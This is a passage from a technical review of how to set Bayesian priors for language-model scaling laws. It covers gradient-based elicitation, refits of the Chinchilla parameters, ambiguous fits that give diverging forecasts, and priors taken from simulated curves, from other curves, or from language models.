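This requires differentiating a random simulation with respect to the hyperparameters, which is possible if the randomness is separated from them. For example, a draw from a normal prior with mean m and standard deviation s can be written as m + s·z, where z is a standard normal draw. With z held fixed, the derivatives with respect to m and s are 1 and z. Whole-number outcomes, such as the number of questions a model answers correctly, need a continuous approximation because a count has no useful derivative.

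An earlier version of the method, also from 2024, used independent priors from standard families. The later one uses a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns simple random numbers u into draws from a complicated joint distribution through a series of reversible steps. If g is the function that takes θ back to u, the density of the prior is

p(θ) = p_u(g(θ))·|det g′(θ)|

where the determinant corrects for stretching and squeezing. The flow can represent skewed priors and dependence between parameters, and its hyperparameters are the weights of the network.

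Bockting and colleagues tested the flow on four simulated experts, whose answers they generated from known priors, and ran each case 30 times. In the case with two parameters and a count as the outcome, the 30 runs gave nearly the same prior. The other three cases used a regression on three groups with four parameters. There, the answers simulated from the fitted priors closely matched the supplied ones, but the priors for one or both of the differences between groups varied noticeably from run to run. This variation is unsurprising because the program had to set 205,872 weights from 20 quantiles and six correlations.

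A serious limitation of the tests is that Bockting and colleagues supplied the exact correlations between the parameters, which they acknowledge most experts could not reasonably provide. The tests show that a flow can reproduce dependence it has been given, but not that it can discover dependence from answers to questions about outcomes.

When the runs disagree, Bockting and colleagues suggest averaging their priors, giving less weight to those with a larger final mismatch. This is safer than picking one prior arbitrarily. But the runs disagree partly because their searches started in different places, so their spread is only a rough guide to what the expert's answers left undetermined.

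The Python package elicito implements both versions. The user specifies the model, the prior, the summaries, the expert's answers and the search settings, and can change one without rewriting the others. In one example, Bockting and Bürkner supplied 12 quantiles for a three-group regression with seven hyperparameters. Five runs of 600 steps matched the quantiles and gave almost the same prior each time. Bockting and Bürkner then replaced the standard families with a flow, kept the same quantiles and required the parameters to be uncorrelated. The five runs still agreed on the centres of the priors but disagreed substantially on the spreads. Much of the earlier agreement on the spreads must therefore have come from the assumed families.

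### The loop for a scaling curve

For a scaling law with an unknown floor, it helps to replace the coefficient A with a loss the expert can picture:

L(C) = E + (L₂₂ − E)·(C/10^22)^(−a)

L₂₂ is the loss on the curve at 10^22 operations. The new form describes the same curve but suits programs that treat parameters as independent. In the straight-line example, log₁₀A and the exponent had a correlation of 0.999 under one prior, which independent priors could not represent.

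Suppose the analyst chooses normal priors for L₂₂ and E and a log-normal prior for a, which keeps it positive. This gives six hyperparameters, a centre and a spread for each parameter. The expert gives quartiles and a median for the loss at 10^22, 10^24 and 10^26 operations, nine answers in all. A separate question about repeated runs fixes the scatter. The loop is then:

1. Choose starting values for the six hyperparameters.
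2. Draw 10,000 sets of L₂₂, E and a from the prior.
3. For each set, calculate the losses at the three scales and add random scatter. The set 2.31, 1.85 and 0.12, for example, gives 2.31, 2.11 and 2.00 before scatter.
4. Find the quartiles and median of the simulated losses at each scale, subtract the expert's answers, and add up the nine squared differences.
5. Move the hyperparameters a small step in the direction that reduces this sum fastest.
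6. Repeat from step 2 until the sum stops falling.
7. Run the whole search again from other starting values and compare the priors.
8. Show the expert the curves that each prior implies, and ask more questions if any of them look wrong.

This example covers one step of the search. The search starts from a floor of 1.80 and an exponent of 0.10, with a step size of 0.1. The expert's medians are the hypothetical ones from the straight-line example. To keep the arithmetic short, the calculation uses only the medians and takes the implied median to be the loss at the central parameter values.

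| | Start | After one step | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of L₂₂ | 2.300 | 2.302 | |
| Centre of E | 1.800 | 1.803 | |
| Centre of a | 0.100 | 0.092 | |
| Median loss at 10^22 | 2.300 | 2.302 | 2.300 |
| Median loss at 10^24 | 2.115 | 2.129 | 2.116 |
| Median loss at 10^26 | 1.999 | 2.016 | 2.020 |
| Sum of squared differences | 0.00044 | 0.00019 | |

At the start, nearly all the mismatch is at 10^26, where the implied loss is 0.021 too low. A small increase in the exponent would lower that loss by 1.83 times the increase, so the search reduces the exponent. The sum of squares falls by more than half, and every median is now within 0.015 of the expert's. But the curve that passes through all three answers has an exponent of 0.14, so the first step moved the exponent in the wrong direction. An analyst who stopped here would have a good match but a poor estimate of the exponent, which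 is why step 7 matters and why the search should continue well past the point where the match looks good.

Assuming that E and a are independent causes a different problem. Suppose the expert's standard deviations are 0.05 for the floor and 0.03 for the exponent, with a correlation of 0.8 because a higher floor requires a larger exponent to fit the same known results. If L₂₂ is fixed at 2.30, the expert's standard deviation for the curve at 10^26 is about 0.036. Independent priors with the same spreads would imply 0.063. To match the expert's answer at 10^26, the search would have to shrink the spreads by about 40%, and the prior would then overstate how precisely the expert knows both parameters.

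The analyst can avoid this by adding the correlation as a seventh hyperparameter and asking a question that helps to determine it. The question can give the expert a hypothetical result, as in the 1980 method. The computer selects the simulated cases whose loss at 10^22 is close to the hypothetical value, finds their median loss at 10^24, and compares it with the expert's revised median. This selection has no useful derivative, so the analyst would use a random search or a smooth approximation for that part.

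### Checking the prior with the expert

The analyst can run some checks without an expert. Bockting and colleagues recommend changing one hyperparameter at a time and seeing which simulated answers change. If none do, the planned questions cannot determine that hyperparameter, and the analyst needs different ones. They also recommend a rehearsal with a simulated expert. For a scaling law, the analyst would choose a prior on L₂₂, E and a, generate the nine answers from it and run the loop on them. If the answers match but the loop returns a different prior, the program may be working properly and the questions may be too weak to determine the prior.

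Bockting and Bürkner advise showing the real expert the priors from the different runs once the searches have finished. If some look implausible, the answers so far are not enough, and the analyst should ask for more. If all look plausible, the analyst can pick one or average them. For scaling researchers, it would make sense to show each prior as a few dozen curves drawn from it, extended to scales that the questions left out. An expert who gave sensible quartiles up to 10^26 might still reject a prior in which many curves are almost flat by 10^28.

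If a mismatch remains after every search, the formula may be wrong for this expert. Every curve in the three-parameter family flattens as compute grows, so no prior on its parameters can make the expected loss fall by 0.10 between 10^22 and 10^24 and then by 0.15 between 10^24 and 10^26. An expert who anticipates a better training method might expect that pattern. The analyst then has to change the curve or agree with the expert that the questions assume a fixed method. Forcing the fit would hide the disagreement, as it could have with the growth curve at age 2.

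There is little evidence on how well such feedback works. The five students are the only people questioned in any of these tests, and the papers report no case in which an expert rejected a fitted prior and improved it. Mikkola and colleagues say realistic trials are expensive because skilled people must spend weeks or months building models, and there must be enough of them to average out large individual differences. Until someone runs such a trial, an expert's approval of a fitted prior is weak evidence, since people may accept a plausible-looking curve they would never have drawn themselves. Asking for a forecast at a new scale before showing the fitted curve would be a stricter check.

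## Loss curves that fit the same data but disagree at larger scale

A scaling law fitted to measured losses can be as poorly determined as one based on expert forecasts. The training runs behind the Chinchilla law are a clear example, because several teams have fitted the same formula to them.

### Three sets of Chinchilla parameters

The table compares the parameters that Hoffmann's team estimated in 2022 with two refits by Besiroglu and colleagues. Standard errors for the refits are in brackets. One is the 240-run refit already described. The other adds five runs that the formula fits badly, in which the models were trained on very little text for their size.

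| Parameter | Original, 2022 | Refit, 240 runs | Refit, 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) | 463 (145) |
| a | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.02) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| b | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.05) |

The 2022 values differ from the refits largely because of a fault in the original calculation, which Hoffmann's team has confirmed. The team minimised the average error over the runs instead of the total. Averaging leaves the minimum in the same place but makes the values hundreds of times smaller, which caused the optimizer to stop too early. The same fault made the error bars too narrow. The team estimated uncertainty by refitting the curve to resampled data, but each refit barely moved from its starting point, so the refits agreed almost perfectly. The reported interval for the ratio b/(a + b)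 was 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs.

The fault also affected the recommended ratio of training tokens to weights. The 2022 parameters imply about 70 tokens per weight, although Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla on 20. The refit to 240 runs agrees with 20, but for training runs of 10^26 operations or more, it is consistent with anything from 4 to 40.

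The parameters look very different, but the losses they imply are close wherever there are data. For models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the three curves give:

| Weights | Training compute | Original, 2022 | Refit, 240 runs | Refit, 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 7.5 × 10^18 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.92 | 1.97 | 2.01 |
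| 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.79 | 1.88 | 1.94 |

The largest models in the data had about 16 billion weights. The 2022 curve fits the whole dataset significantly worse than the 240-run refit, so we can set aside its forecast for a model with a trillion weights. But the two refits differ only in whether they include five unusual runs, and including those runs changes the forecast loss by 0.06.

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) repeated the 240-run fit and got nearly the same values, with a floor of 1.817 and exponents of 0.347 and 0.367. But when they fitted the data exponent separately for each model size, most values fell between 0.3 and 0.6. The standard error of 0.02 is based on the assumption that one exponent applies to every size, and it is too small if the exponent varies with size.

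### Equally good fits, different forecasts

The usual fitting procedure returns one set of parameters and does not identify others that fit the data about as well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for such alternatives in four published scaling ladders, which are sets of training runs at increasing scales.

| Ladder | Runs fitted | Range of training compute |
|---|---|---|
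| Apple's runs on the DCLM text collection | 149 | 1.1 × 10^18 to 3.8 × 10^22 |
| Delphi, an open set of models | 81 | 3.3 × 10^18 to 3.6 × 10^20 |
| Chinchilla | 123 | 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 |
| Meta's Llama 3 | 133 | 6 × 10^18 to 1 × 10^22 |

For each ladder, they first fitted the five-parameter law with the Chinchilla paper's method, which starts an optimizer from each point on a grid and keeps the best result. They tried grids with 2, 5 and 8 values per parameter, which gave 32, 3,125 and 32,768 starting points. They then searched for other parameter values whose fitting error was no larger, and looked among these for the highest and lowest forecasts at 300 times the ladder's largest compute, with 20 tokens per weight.

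The grid closest to the original one had 3,125 starting points. With that grid, the two extreme fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder. Both fits matched the data at least as well as the curve the procedure returned.

Some of this disagreement arises because the optimizer does not find the best fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote a slower algorithm that divides the parameter space into boxes, calculates a lower bound on the fitting error in each box, and discards the boxes that cannot contain the best fit. With it, they found that the fits from 3,125 starting points had errors between 2% and 180% above the minimum. If the optimizer had found a better fit, fewer other curves would have matched the data as closely. The search for extreme forecasts was also not exhaustive, so it may have missed some. The factors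 of 14 to 146 therefore describe the risk to someone who uses the standard procedure, and the range of forecasts consistent with the data may be wider or narrower.

Mlodozeniec and Frei used a synthetic example to exclude disagreement caused by the optimizer. They generated ten losses for compute between 10^17 and 10^21 operations, with 2% noise, and fitted the three-parameter law in compute. Two of the fitted curves had errors that differed by less than 0.12% and were provably within 1% of the minimum. At 3 × 10^23 operations, these two curves disagreed by a factor of 74.6 in compute. All the fits within 1% of the minimum gave losses between 0.120 and 0.239 at that scale.

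This example is harsh and deliberately ambiguous. The true curve has no floor and consists of two power laws joined at 1.7 × 10^18 operations, with an exponent of 0.47 before the join and 0.33 after it. Continuing it to 3 × 10^23 operations gives a loss of about 0.045, well below every near-optimal forecast. The fitted formula could match the change of slope only as the approach to a floor. The fitting error implies that the fitted curves missed the ten points by about 6% on average, three times the noise, so an analyst who plotted the errors would have had reason to distrust the formula. The range of forecasts from good fits cannot be relied on to contain the true loss, because it covers only curves of the assumed shape.

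### Two curves with different floors

In the straight-line example, several floors fitted an expert's two answers equally well. A third result may not settle the matter either. Let x be compute relative to a developer's smallest run, and compare

L(x) = 1.7 + 1.0·x^(−0.100)

L(x) = 1.9 + 0.8·x^(−0.134)

| x | Loss with floor 1.7 | Loss with floor 1.9 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.700 | 2.700 | 0.000 |
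| 10 | 2.494 | 2.488 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 2.331 | 2.332 | 0.001 |
| 10^3 | 2.201 | 2.217 | 0.016 |
| 10^4 | 2.098 | 2.133 | 0.035 |
| 10^6 | 1.951 | 2.026 | 0.074 |
| 10^8 | 1.858 | 1.968 | 0.109 |

A developer with runs at 1, 10 and 100 can tell these curves apart only by a difference of 0.007 in the loss at the middle run. Besiroglu and colleagues could read the Chinchilla losses from the chart only to within about 0.01, which is larger than this difference.

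The exponent depends on how much the gains shrink from one tenfold increase to the next. The floor cancels when one loss is subtracted from another, which leaves

(L(10) − L(100)) / (L(1) − L(10)) = 10^(−a)

The ratio is 0.79 for the lower floor and 0.73 for the higher one. Each gain is a small difference between two much larger losses, so a slight error in the middle loss greatly changes the fitted exponent and floor. If the true curve has a floor of 1.7 and the developer measures the middle loss 0.01 too low, fitting the three points gives an exponent of 0.148 and a floor of 1.95. Measuring it 0.01 too high gives an exponent of 0.053 and a floor of 0.98.

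Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) also found this instability in practice. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, they fitted curves to separate samples of training runs on models with 4 to 34 million weights. The curves agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely. Lourie and colleagues conclude that an estimate of the floor is unreliable until the curve has begun to level off.

Leaving out the floor amounts to assuming that E is zero, so it does not avoid the problem. For the curves above, a power law with no floor that passes through the losses at 1 and 100 would have an exponent of 0.032 and would forecast a loss of 1.74 at 10^6, far below both of the other forecasts. Barkeshli and colleagues compared fits with and without a floor on six models from Pythia, a family of open language models. Dropping the floor changed the exponent by a factor of nearly two and made the mean squared error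 almost ten times larger. The exponent from a fit without a floor is a different quantity from the exponent in a curve with one.

The two curves also show why factors like 14, 74.6 and 146 need careful interpretation. Close to a floor, a modest difference in predicted loss corresponds to a very large difference in compute. The curve with floor 1.7 reaches a loss of 2.026 with 13 times less compute than the curve with floor 1.9. For a loss of 1.951, the ratio is about 800, and the curve with floor 1.9 never reaches a loss of 1.89.

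### What a different choice of runs can settle

Some ambiguity disappears if the developer trains different models at the same scales. Suppose that every run uses the same number of tokens per weight, k, and that the model and data exponents are equal. Then D = kN, and the two-input law becomes

L = E + (A + B·k^(−a))·N^(−a)

The runs determine the sum in brackets but not A and B separately. With an exponent of 0.35 and 20 tokens per weight, A = 500 and B = 1,000 give almost the same losses as A = 150 and B = 2,000 at any model size. At 200 tokens per weight, the two pairs give losses that differ by 0.14 for a model with a billion weights.

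Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show that exponents that are close but not equal cause nearly the same problem. They trained about 1,900 small models, with 5 to 77 million parameters, and compared runs at fixed ratios of tokens to parameters with runs that varied size and data more freely. The more varied runs gave better predictions for held-out models in 97.3% of comparisons. They also checked 24 published sets of runs and found that 13 had too little variety in their ratios to meet the target for estimating A and B reliably, although most of these missed it by a modest margin. The Chinchilla runs met the target, with ratios from 0.04 to 341.

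An analyst who asks experts only about models trained on 20 tokens per weight will likewise learn almost nothing about how the loss splits between the model-size term and the data term, however many sizes the questions cover. Adding a question about a billion-weight model trained on 200 billion tokens would help a lot. Experts should find this question fairly easy, since developers often train smaller models on far more text than the compute-optimal amount.

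Published exponents can also mislead an expert who answers from memory. To estimate them, many labs train models of different sizes at each of several compute budgets, fit a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of size, and take its lowest point as the best size. A line through the best sizes then gives the exponent for how size should grow with compute. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, applied this method to noise-free losses from known curves and still got wrong answers. When the exponents for model size and data differ, the true loss is not a parabola, so every estimate of the best size is off by a constant factor. This error grows with the range of sizes tested. If the tested sizes are also centred further from the best size at larger budgets, the estimated exponent for growth with compute is wrong too.

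Fitting parabolas to the published Llama 3 runs gave a recommended token count about 60% higher than fitting the loss formula directly, at the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used to train the largest Llama 3 model. Czech and colleagues estimate that using the higher count would cost 6.5% of the training budget, or $1.4 million. The parabola method doesn't estimate the loss floor, so an expert who knows only its results has no particular reason to hold a view on the floor.

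### When the runs cannot decide, the prior does

More variety in the ratio of tokens to weights does not help estimate the floor. Suppose the developer in the two-curve example has one run each at x = 1, 10 and 100, each with a scatter of 0.02, and the three losses fall exactly on the curve with floor 1.7. These results are only 1.06 times as likely under that curve as under the other. An analyst who began with 80% on the lower floor ends with 81%, and one who began with 20% ends with 21%. Their average forecasts of the loss at x = 10^6 are 1.97 and 2.01, and the difference comes almost entirely from their priors.

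An assumption about floors can reverse a practical conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared language models that normalize before each block with models that normalize after it. Normalization layers keep the numbers inside the network in a workable range. When each design had its own floor, the fitted curves implied that normalizing after each block would eventually overtake normalizing before it, at scales larger than any they had tested. When both designs had to share a floor, normalizing before each block stayed ahead. They preferred normalizing before each block, partly because it was easier to tune and scaled better within the range of the data. Requiring a common floor is a strong prior on the difference between two parameters, even though nobody expressed it as a probability distribution.

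More runs could in principle replace the prior. If the losses at 1 and 100 are fixed, about 120 runs at x = 10 would separate the two curves as well as a single run at 10^6, for roughly a thousandth of the compute. But this works only for errors that average out, such as variation from random starting weights. Poor tuning affects every run at a given scale in the same direction, and Lourie and colleagues found that small models are especially sensitive to it. The researchers needed to try 256 configurations at each scale to get an accurate law.

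The formula may also be wrong. *Skaling* (2026) fits several formulas to runs that used less compute, then tests them on 112 runs that used more. The usual formula, which adds a model term and a data term, had 3.9 times the error of one that couples the two. It did worst near the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to weights, where its error averaged 3.47%. For a loss near 2, that is about 0.07, as large as the gap between the example curves at 10^6. Repeating small runs would not reveal this kind of error.

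### Which scale to ask about

The developer's runs cannot separate the two curves, and most of the obvious questions to ask an expert have the same weakness. For example, an analyst could ask for the probability that a run at x = 10 will have a loss below 2.491, which is halfway between the curves. With a scatter of 0.02, an expert who is certain of the lower floor should say 43%, and one who is certain of the higher floor should say 57%. An expert who is unsure which curve is right should give an answer within that 14-point range, so an error of 5 points in the answer changes the implied probability of each curve by nearly 40 points.

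At x = 10^6, the corresponding question, whether the loss will be below 1.988, is the one that separates the curves. An expert certain of the lower floor would say 97%, and one certain of the higher floor would say 3%. An expert who says 40% therefore gives the lower floor a probability of 39%. A slip of 5 points in the answer changes that implied probability by only about 5 points.

*Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses similar reasoning to choose training runs. Its method keeps several plausible fits and picks the run that should most reduce the uncertainty of forecasts at the target scale, allowing for the compute the run needs. It often came close to the accuracy of using all the available runs with about 10% of the compute. Asking an expert about a huge run uses no compute, so saving compute is no reason to ask about a smaller one.

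Experts are least certain about scales beyond those at which they have seen results. Zhao and Ren (2026) note in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that forecasts become less certain farther from the data, even when the formula is right. A change in the training data or method can also alter the curve itself. An expert might be confident that the loss floor is 1.7 for today's methods but still give a wide range for the loss of a run a million times larger.

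The next table allows for this by adding uncertainty about methods, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.02 for every tenfold increase in x beyond 100. Each entry is the difference in percentage points between the two certain experts' answers.

| x | Scatter only | Scatter and uncertainty about methods |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 13 |
| 10^3 | 31 | 22 |
| 10^4 | 62 | 30 |
| 10^6 | 94 | 35 |
| 10^8 | 99 | 35 |

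With the extra uncertainty, a question about 10^8 is no better than one about 10^6, and a question about 10^4 is nearly as good as either. The 10^4 question also concerns a run that someone might train soon. If x = 1 stands for 10^20 operations, 10^4 stands for 10^24, which is more than Chinchilla used but well within reach of a large lab. The analyst would do well to ask about two or three widely spaced scales beyond the data, starting with the nearest one at which the plausible curves differ by more than the scatter. Lourie and colleagues give similar advice for training runs, because they expect a few well-separated scales to be far more informative than many scales close together.

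If the question assumes a fixed data mixture and training recipe, most of the extra uncertainty disappears and the answers move closer to the values in the middle column. But the forecast is then harder to check, because a lab using a thousand times more compute will almost certainly have changed the recipe.

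## Priors for scaling curves built without experts

An analyst can set a prior for a scaling law without experts by designing it, estimating it from other curves or asking a language model for it. All of these take less effort than interviewing busy researchers, so an expert prior is worth the trouble only if it leads to better forecasts.

### A network trained on simulated curves

Lee and colleagues put most of their prior knowledge into the shapes a curve can take. They wrote a program that samples curves from three families. Curves in the first fall smoothly. Those in the second fall in two to four segments, joined at randomly placed breaks. Those in the third fall, rise and fall again, a pattern called double descent that is seen in some models as they grow or train on more data.

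Each falling segment follows one of two formulas, chosen at random. One is

y = a(1/x + d)^b

where y is the error, x is the scale, and d makes the curve level off. The size of the exponent b has a log-normal prior with a median of 0.14 and a 90% range of 0.03 to 0.70. The other formula also allows a flat start. The program then stretches each segment to run between a highest value, drawn uniformly from 0.2 to 1.2, and a lowest value, drawn uniformly between zero and the highest. Finally, it adds noise.

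Lee and colleagues adjusted the settings by eye to match real curves. This resembles predictive elicitation with the analysts as their own experts, because they judged results instead of parameters. However, they never stated probabilities.

They then trained a neural network on 1.6 million simulated curves. The network took the first part of each curve and output a probability distribution for the rest, and training increased the probability it assigned to the true continuation. A perfectly trained network would output the exact Bayesian forecast under the prior. Training takes about 2.6 hours on one GPU, after which forecasting a real curve is almost instant. However, the network gives no posterior for the floor or the exponent, so analysts need another method to estimate those parameters.

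Lee and colleagues compared the network with point fits, which return a single best curve, and with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws many sets of parameters from the posterior. MCMC also requires priors, so for the power law with a floor, they used the same log-normal prior on the exponent and a uniform prior from 0 to 1 on the floor. The table shows typical errors on the hidden part of each curve, as approximate percentages.

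| Method | Image classification (72 curves) | Language tasks (44) | Language model training (192) | Double descent (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with floor, point fit | 8.2 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 11.4 |
| Power law with floor, MCMC | 7.8 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 12.0 |
| Power law with flat start, point fit | 4.2 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Power law with breaks, point fit | 4.1 | 2.2 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Trained network | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

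The first two rows show that a weak prior on the parameters barely improved a given formula's accuracy, although MCMC provides a measure of uncertainty. The network's advantage seems to come largely from the variety of shapes in its prior. When Lee and colleagues removed the breaks and rises from the simulations, the network's error increased from 2.8% to 3.8% on images and from 3.4% to 7.1% on double descent. The network's uncertainty estimates were also better calibrated than those of any alternative in three of the four groups.

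The language tasks include five curves of language-model loss, which most closely match the scaling laws discussed so far. On these, the plain power law with a floor had an error of 0.10%, slightly lower than the network's 0.13%. Lee and colleagues suggest that a prior allowing for complicated curves can be a distraction when the real curve is simple.

Another design choice, which matters more for frontier models, is to build into the prior an assumption that falling trends continue. If a simulated curve is falling where the network's input ends, the program never adds a break after that point. Lee and colleagues reasoned that almost anything could happen after an unexpected break, so allowing for one would make the forecasts too vague to be useful.

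### Weak priors on the parameters

Wadell and colleagues used a more traditional method, MCMC, to sample the parameters of the two-input law for their chemistry models. The sampling used 138 training runs, on models with 393,000 to 603 million weights, and took less than one CPU-hour. They also multiplied the predicted loss by penalties for a badly chosen learning rate or network shape, which reduced the average error of the fit from 38.5% to 29.1%.

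Their priors were mostly wide. A and B each had a median of 500 and a 95% range from about 10 to 25,000. The data determined the ratio of the two exponents fairly well, at 1.75 with a 95% interval of 1.34 to 2.30, but left the floor uncertain. A ratio that high means data should grow considerably faster than model size, whereas for language models the ratio is close to 1.

The uniform prior on the exponents allowed the fitted exponent on model size to reach about 1. If the analysts had used the Chinchilla estimate of 0.348 and its standard error of 0.02 as their prior, that value would have been more than 30 standard errors from the prior mean.

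A prior that is weak for one kind of data can be strong for another. Wadell and colleagues gave the floor a log-normal prior with a median of 0.01 and a 95% range of about 0.0002 to 0.5. Applied to language models, that prior would give only a 0.5% probability to a floor above 1.82, the Chinchilla estimate.

### Priors learned from other curves

An analyst can estimate a prior from completed curves instead of designing one. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with EdgeBench, a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents. The curves plot scores against the agent's working time rather than training compute, but the statistical problem is similar. The paper uses an agent's scores after 2 and 4 hours to forecast its scores at up to 12 hours, for 252 combinations of five models and 51 tasks.

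One of the curves they fitted was

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

where S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and β is the slope. Two scores cannot determine three parameters. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent scores 20 after 2 hours and 30 after 4. All of these curves pass through both scores:

| Slope β | Ceiling | Score at 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
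| 0.8 | 92 | 50 |
| 1.0 | 60 | 45 |
| 1.5 | 41 | 39 |

To choose between such curves, Liu and colleagues fitted the complete curves of other tasks in the same category, such as games or formal mathematics, and took the median slope, β_cat. They then minimised

(error at 2 hours)² + (error at 4 hours)² + 2·((β − β_cat)/s)²

where s is the spread of the slopes in the category, with a minimum of 0.15. The last term has the same effect as a normal prior on the slope with standard deviation s, if scores scatter around the curve by about 1.4 points.

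The median error was 3.9% at 6 hours and 10.9% at 12 hours, and 38% of the 12-hour forecasts missed by 20% or more. A second curve, with borrowed priors on different parameters, was about as accurate. Both curves used borrowed priors, so the results do not show how much the priors helped.

The test was also easier than forecasting a frontier model. Liu and colleagues excluded the target task from the prior but not the target model, so the prior could include the same agent's work on other tasks. The other curves also all ran for the full 12 hours, whereas a developer planning the largest training run so far has no curves that reach that scale.

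In *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025) studied scaling laws using about 30 loss curves from small GPT-style models that differed in depth and width. They hid some of the curves. Their prior was a hierarchical Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. It treats each model's curve as a variation on a shared curve and learns from the visible curves how the variations are related. It can therefore predict the loss curve of a model that nobody has trained.

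They combined the visible and predicted curves, then fitted a power law without a floor to the lowest losses between 10^18 and 10^20 operations. Training all the models gave an exponent of 0.056.

| Share of full compute spent on visible curves | Predicted exponent | Standard deviation over ten repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 0.043 | 0.002 |
| 34% | 0.052 | 0.005 |
| 85% | 0.059 | 0.006 |

The cheapest option gave the most consistent but least accurate results. Its exponent of 0.043 implies that a tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by 9%, compared with 12% for the exponent from the full set. An analyst who used the agreement between repeats to measure uncertainty would have been badly overconfident.

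*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the idea to families of models. Each family has its own underlying abilities, drawn from a distribution that all the families share. A forecaster could use this distribution as the prior for a new family, which would make the prior about as wide as the spread among past families. That is a sensible starting point if the new family comes from the same distribution.

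### Asking a language model

Language models have read much of the scaling literature, so an analyst could ask one for a prior. Selby, Spriestersbach and colleagues, in *Had enough of experts?*, treat a language model as an interface to scholarly literature for exactly this purpose. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, developed a procedure for linear models:

1. The analyst writes a two-part description of the task.
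2. A language model rewords each part ten times, which gives 100 combinations.
3. For each combination, the model states a mean and a standard deviation for every coefficient.
4. The prior for a coefficient is a mixture of the 100 resulting normal distributions.

For a scaling law with a known floor, the coefficients would be log₁₀A and −a. The procedure is structural elicitation with a language model as the expert.

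The most convincing test used private medical records, which the language models could not have seen. The task was to use home sensors to detect urinary tract infections in people with dementia, and the data covered 371 labelled days from 78 people. The elicited priors gave better accuracy than a standard normal prior for every amount of training data. With the elicited priors, the researchers would have had an equally accurate model 220 days earlier.

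Capstick and colleagues also tried something close to predictive elicitation. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo to predict outcomes for random inputs without showing it any data, then fitted a linear model to its answers. The fitted coefficients differed from those GPT-3.5-turbo had stated directly, and many were centred near zero. They suspect that GPT-3.5-turbo could not use its knowledge when making predictions. If so, asking about parameters worked better than asking about results, whereas Kadane's team expected the opposite for people. GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, however, and newer ones may be more consistent.

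Memorisation is a problem when the data are public. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) points out that hundreds of tutorials give the signs of the coefficients for standard datasets, so a language model may be repeating them from memory instead of reasoning. This risk is especially high for scaling laws. A model asked for the exponent on data might repeat the 0.28 that Hoffmann's team published in 2022, which came from a faulty fit. If it gave the corrected estimate and the analyst then updated on the Chinchilla runs, the same data would count twice, and the standard error would shrink from 0.02 to 0.014 without new evidence.

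Overconfidence is another weakness. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* cites a 2026 study by Hobor and colleagues in which 95% intervals from eleven language models contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time. If the errors were normal and centred on the truth, the intervals would need to be 3.4 to 17 times wider to reach 95%. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports that models gave useful estimates of population statistics on familiar topics but performed poorly on specialised health data. Web search worsened the estimates of models that were already accurate. The exponent of an unreleased model is also a specialised topic, and the relevant results may not be public.

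*Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) compares the suggested priors with the data, which can expose some bad priors. This check would help less with the floor of a scaling law, because small runs barely constrain it.

### When the next model is built differently

| Source of the prior | What it needs | Where it was tested | What goes wrong with a new design |
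|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's design | Knowledge of typical curves | Image, language and chemistry models | A narrow prior excludes the new curve, and a wide one leaves the forecast vague |
| Other curves | Complete curves from similar cases | Agent scores over 12 hours, small language models | The prior pulls the forecast towards past designs |
| Language model | A description of the problem | Mostly medical and social data | The answer may repeat published values for older models |

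Past curves may still be a good guide to a new curve's formula. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 40 changes to the architecture, training method or data of recommendation models. A power law continued to fit, but its coefficients changed. Adding film genres to the prompt, for example, made a model worse with little training data but better with the full amount. Chen and colleagues therefore re-estimate the coefficients for each change, using several small runs. Frontier language models may behave differently, but these results suggest that a curve's formula transfers more reliably than its coefficients.

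In a hypothetical case, a lab's past models have exponents centred on 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a new training method raises the true exponent to 0.15. The loss floor is 1.80. The lab trains two models with the new method, at 10^22 and 10^23 operations. Both losses fall exactly on the new curve, and the smaller run's loss is 2.30. With the scatter of 0.021 in log₁₀ units used earlier, the two runs alone give an exponent of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.03.

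| Prior on the exponent | Posterior mean | Forecast loss at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Past models: 0.10 ± 0.01 | 0.105 | 1.99 |
| Past models, widened: 0.10 ± 0.04 | 0.132 | 1.95 |
| Informed researcher: 0.14 ± 0.03 | 0.145 | 1.93 |

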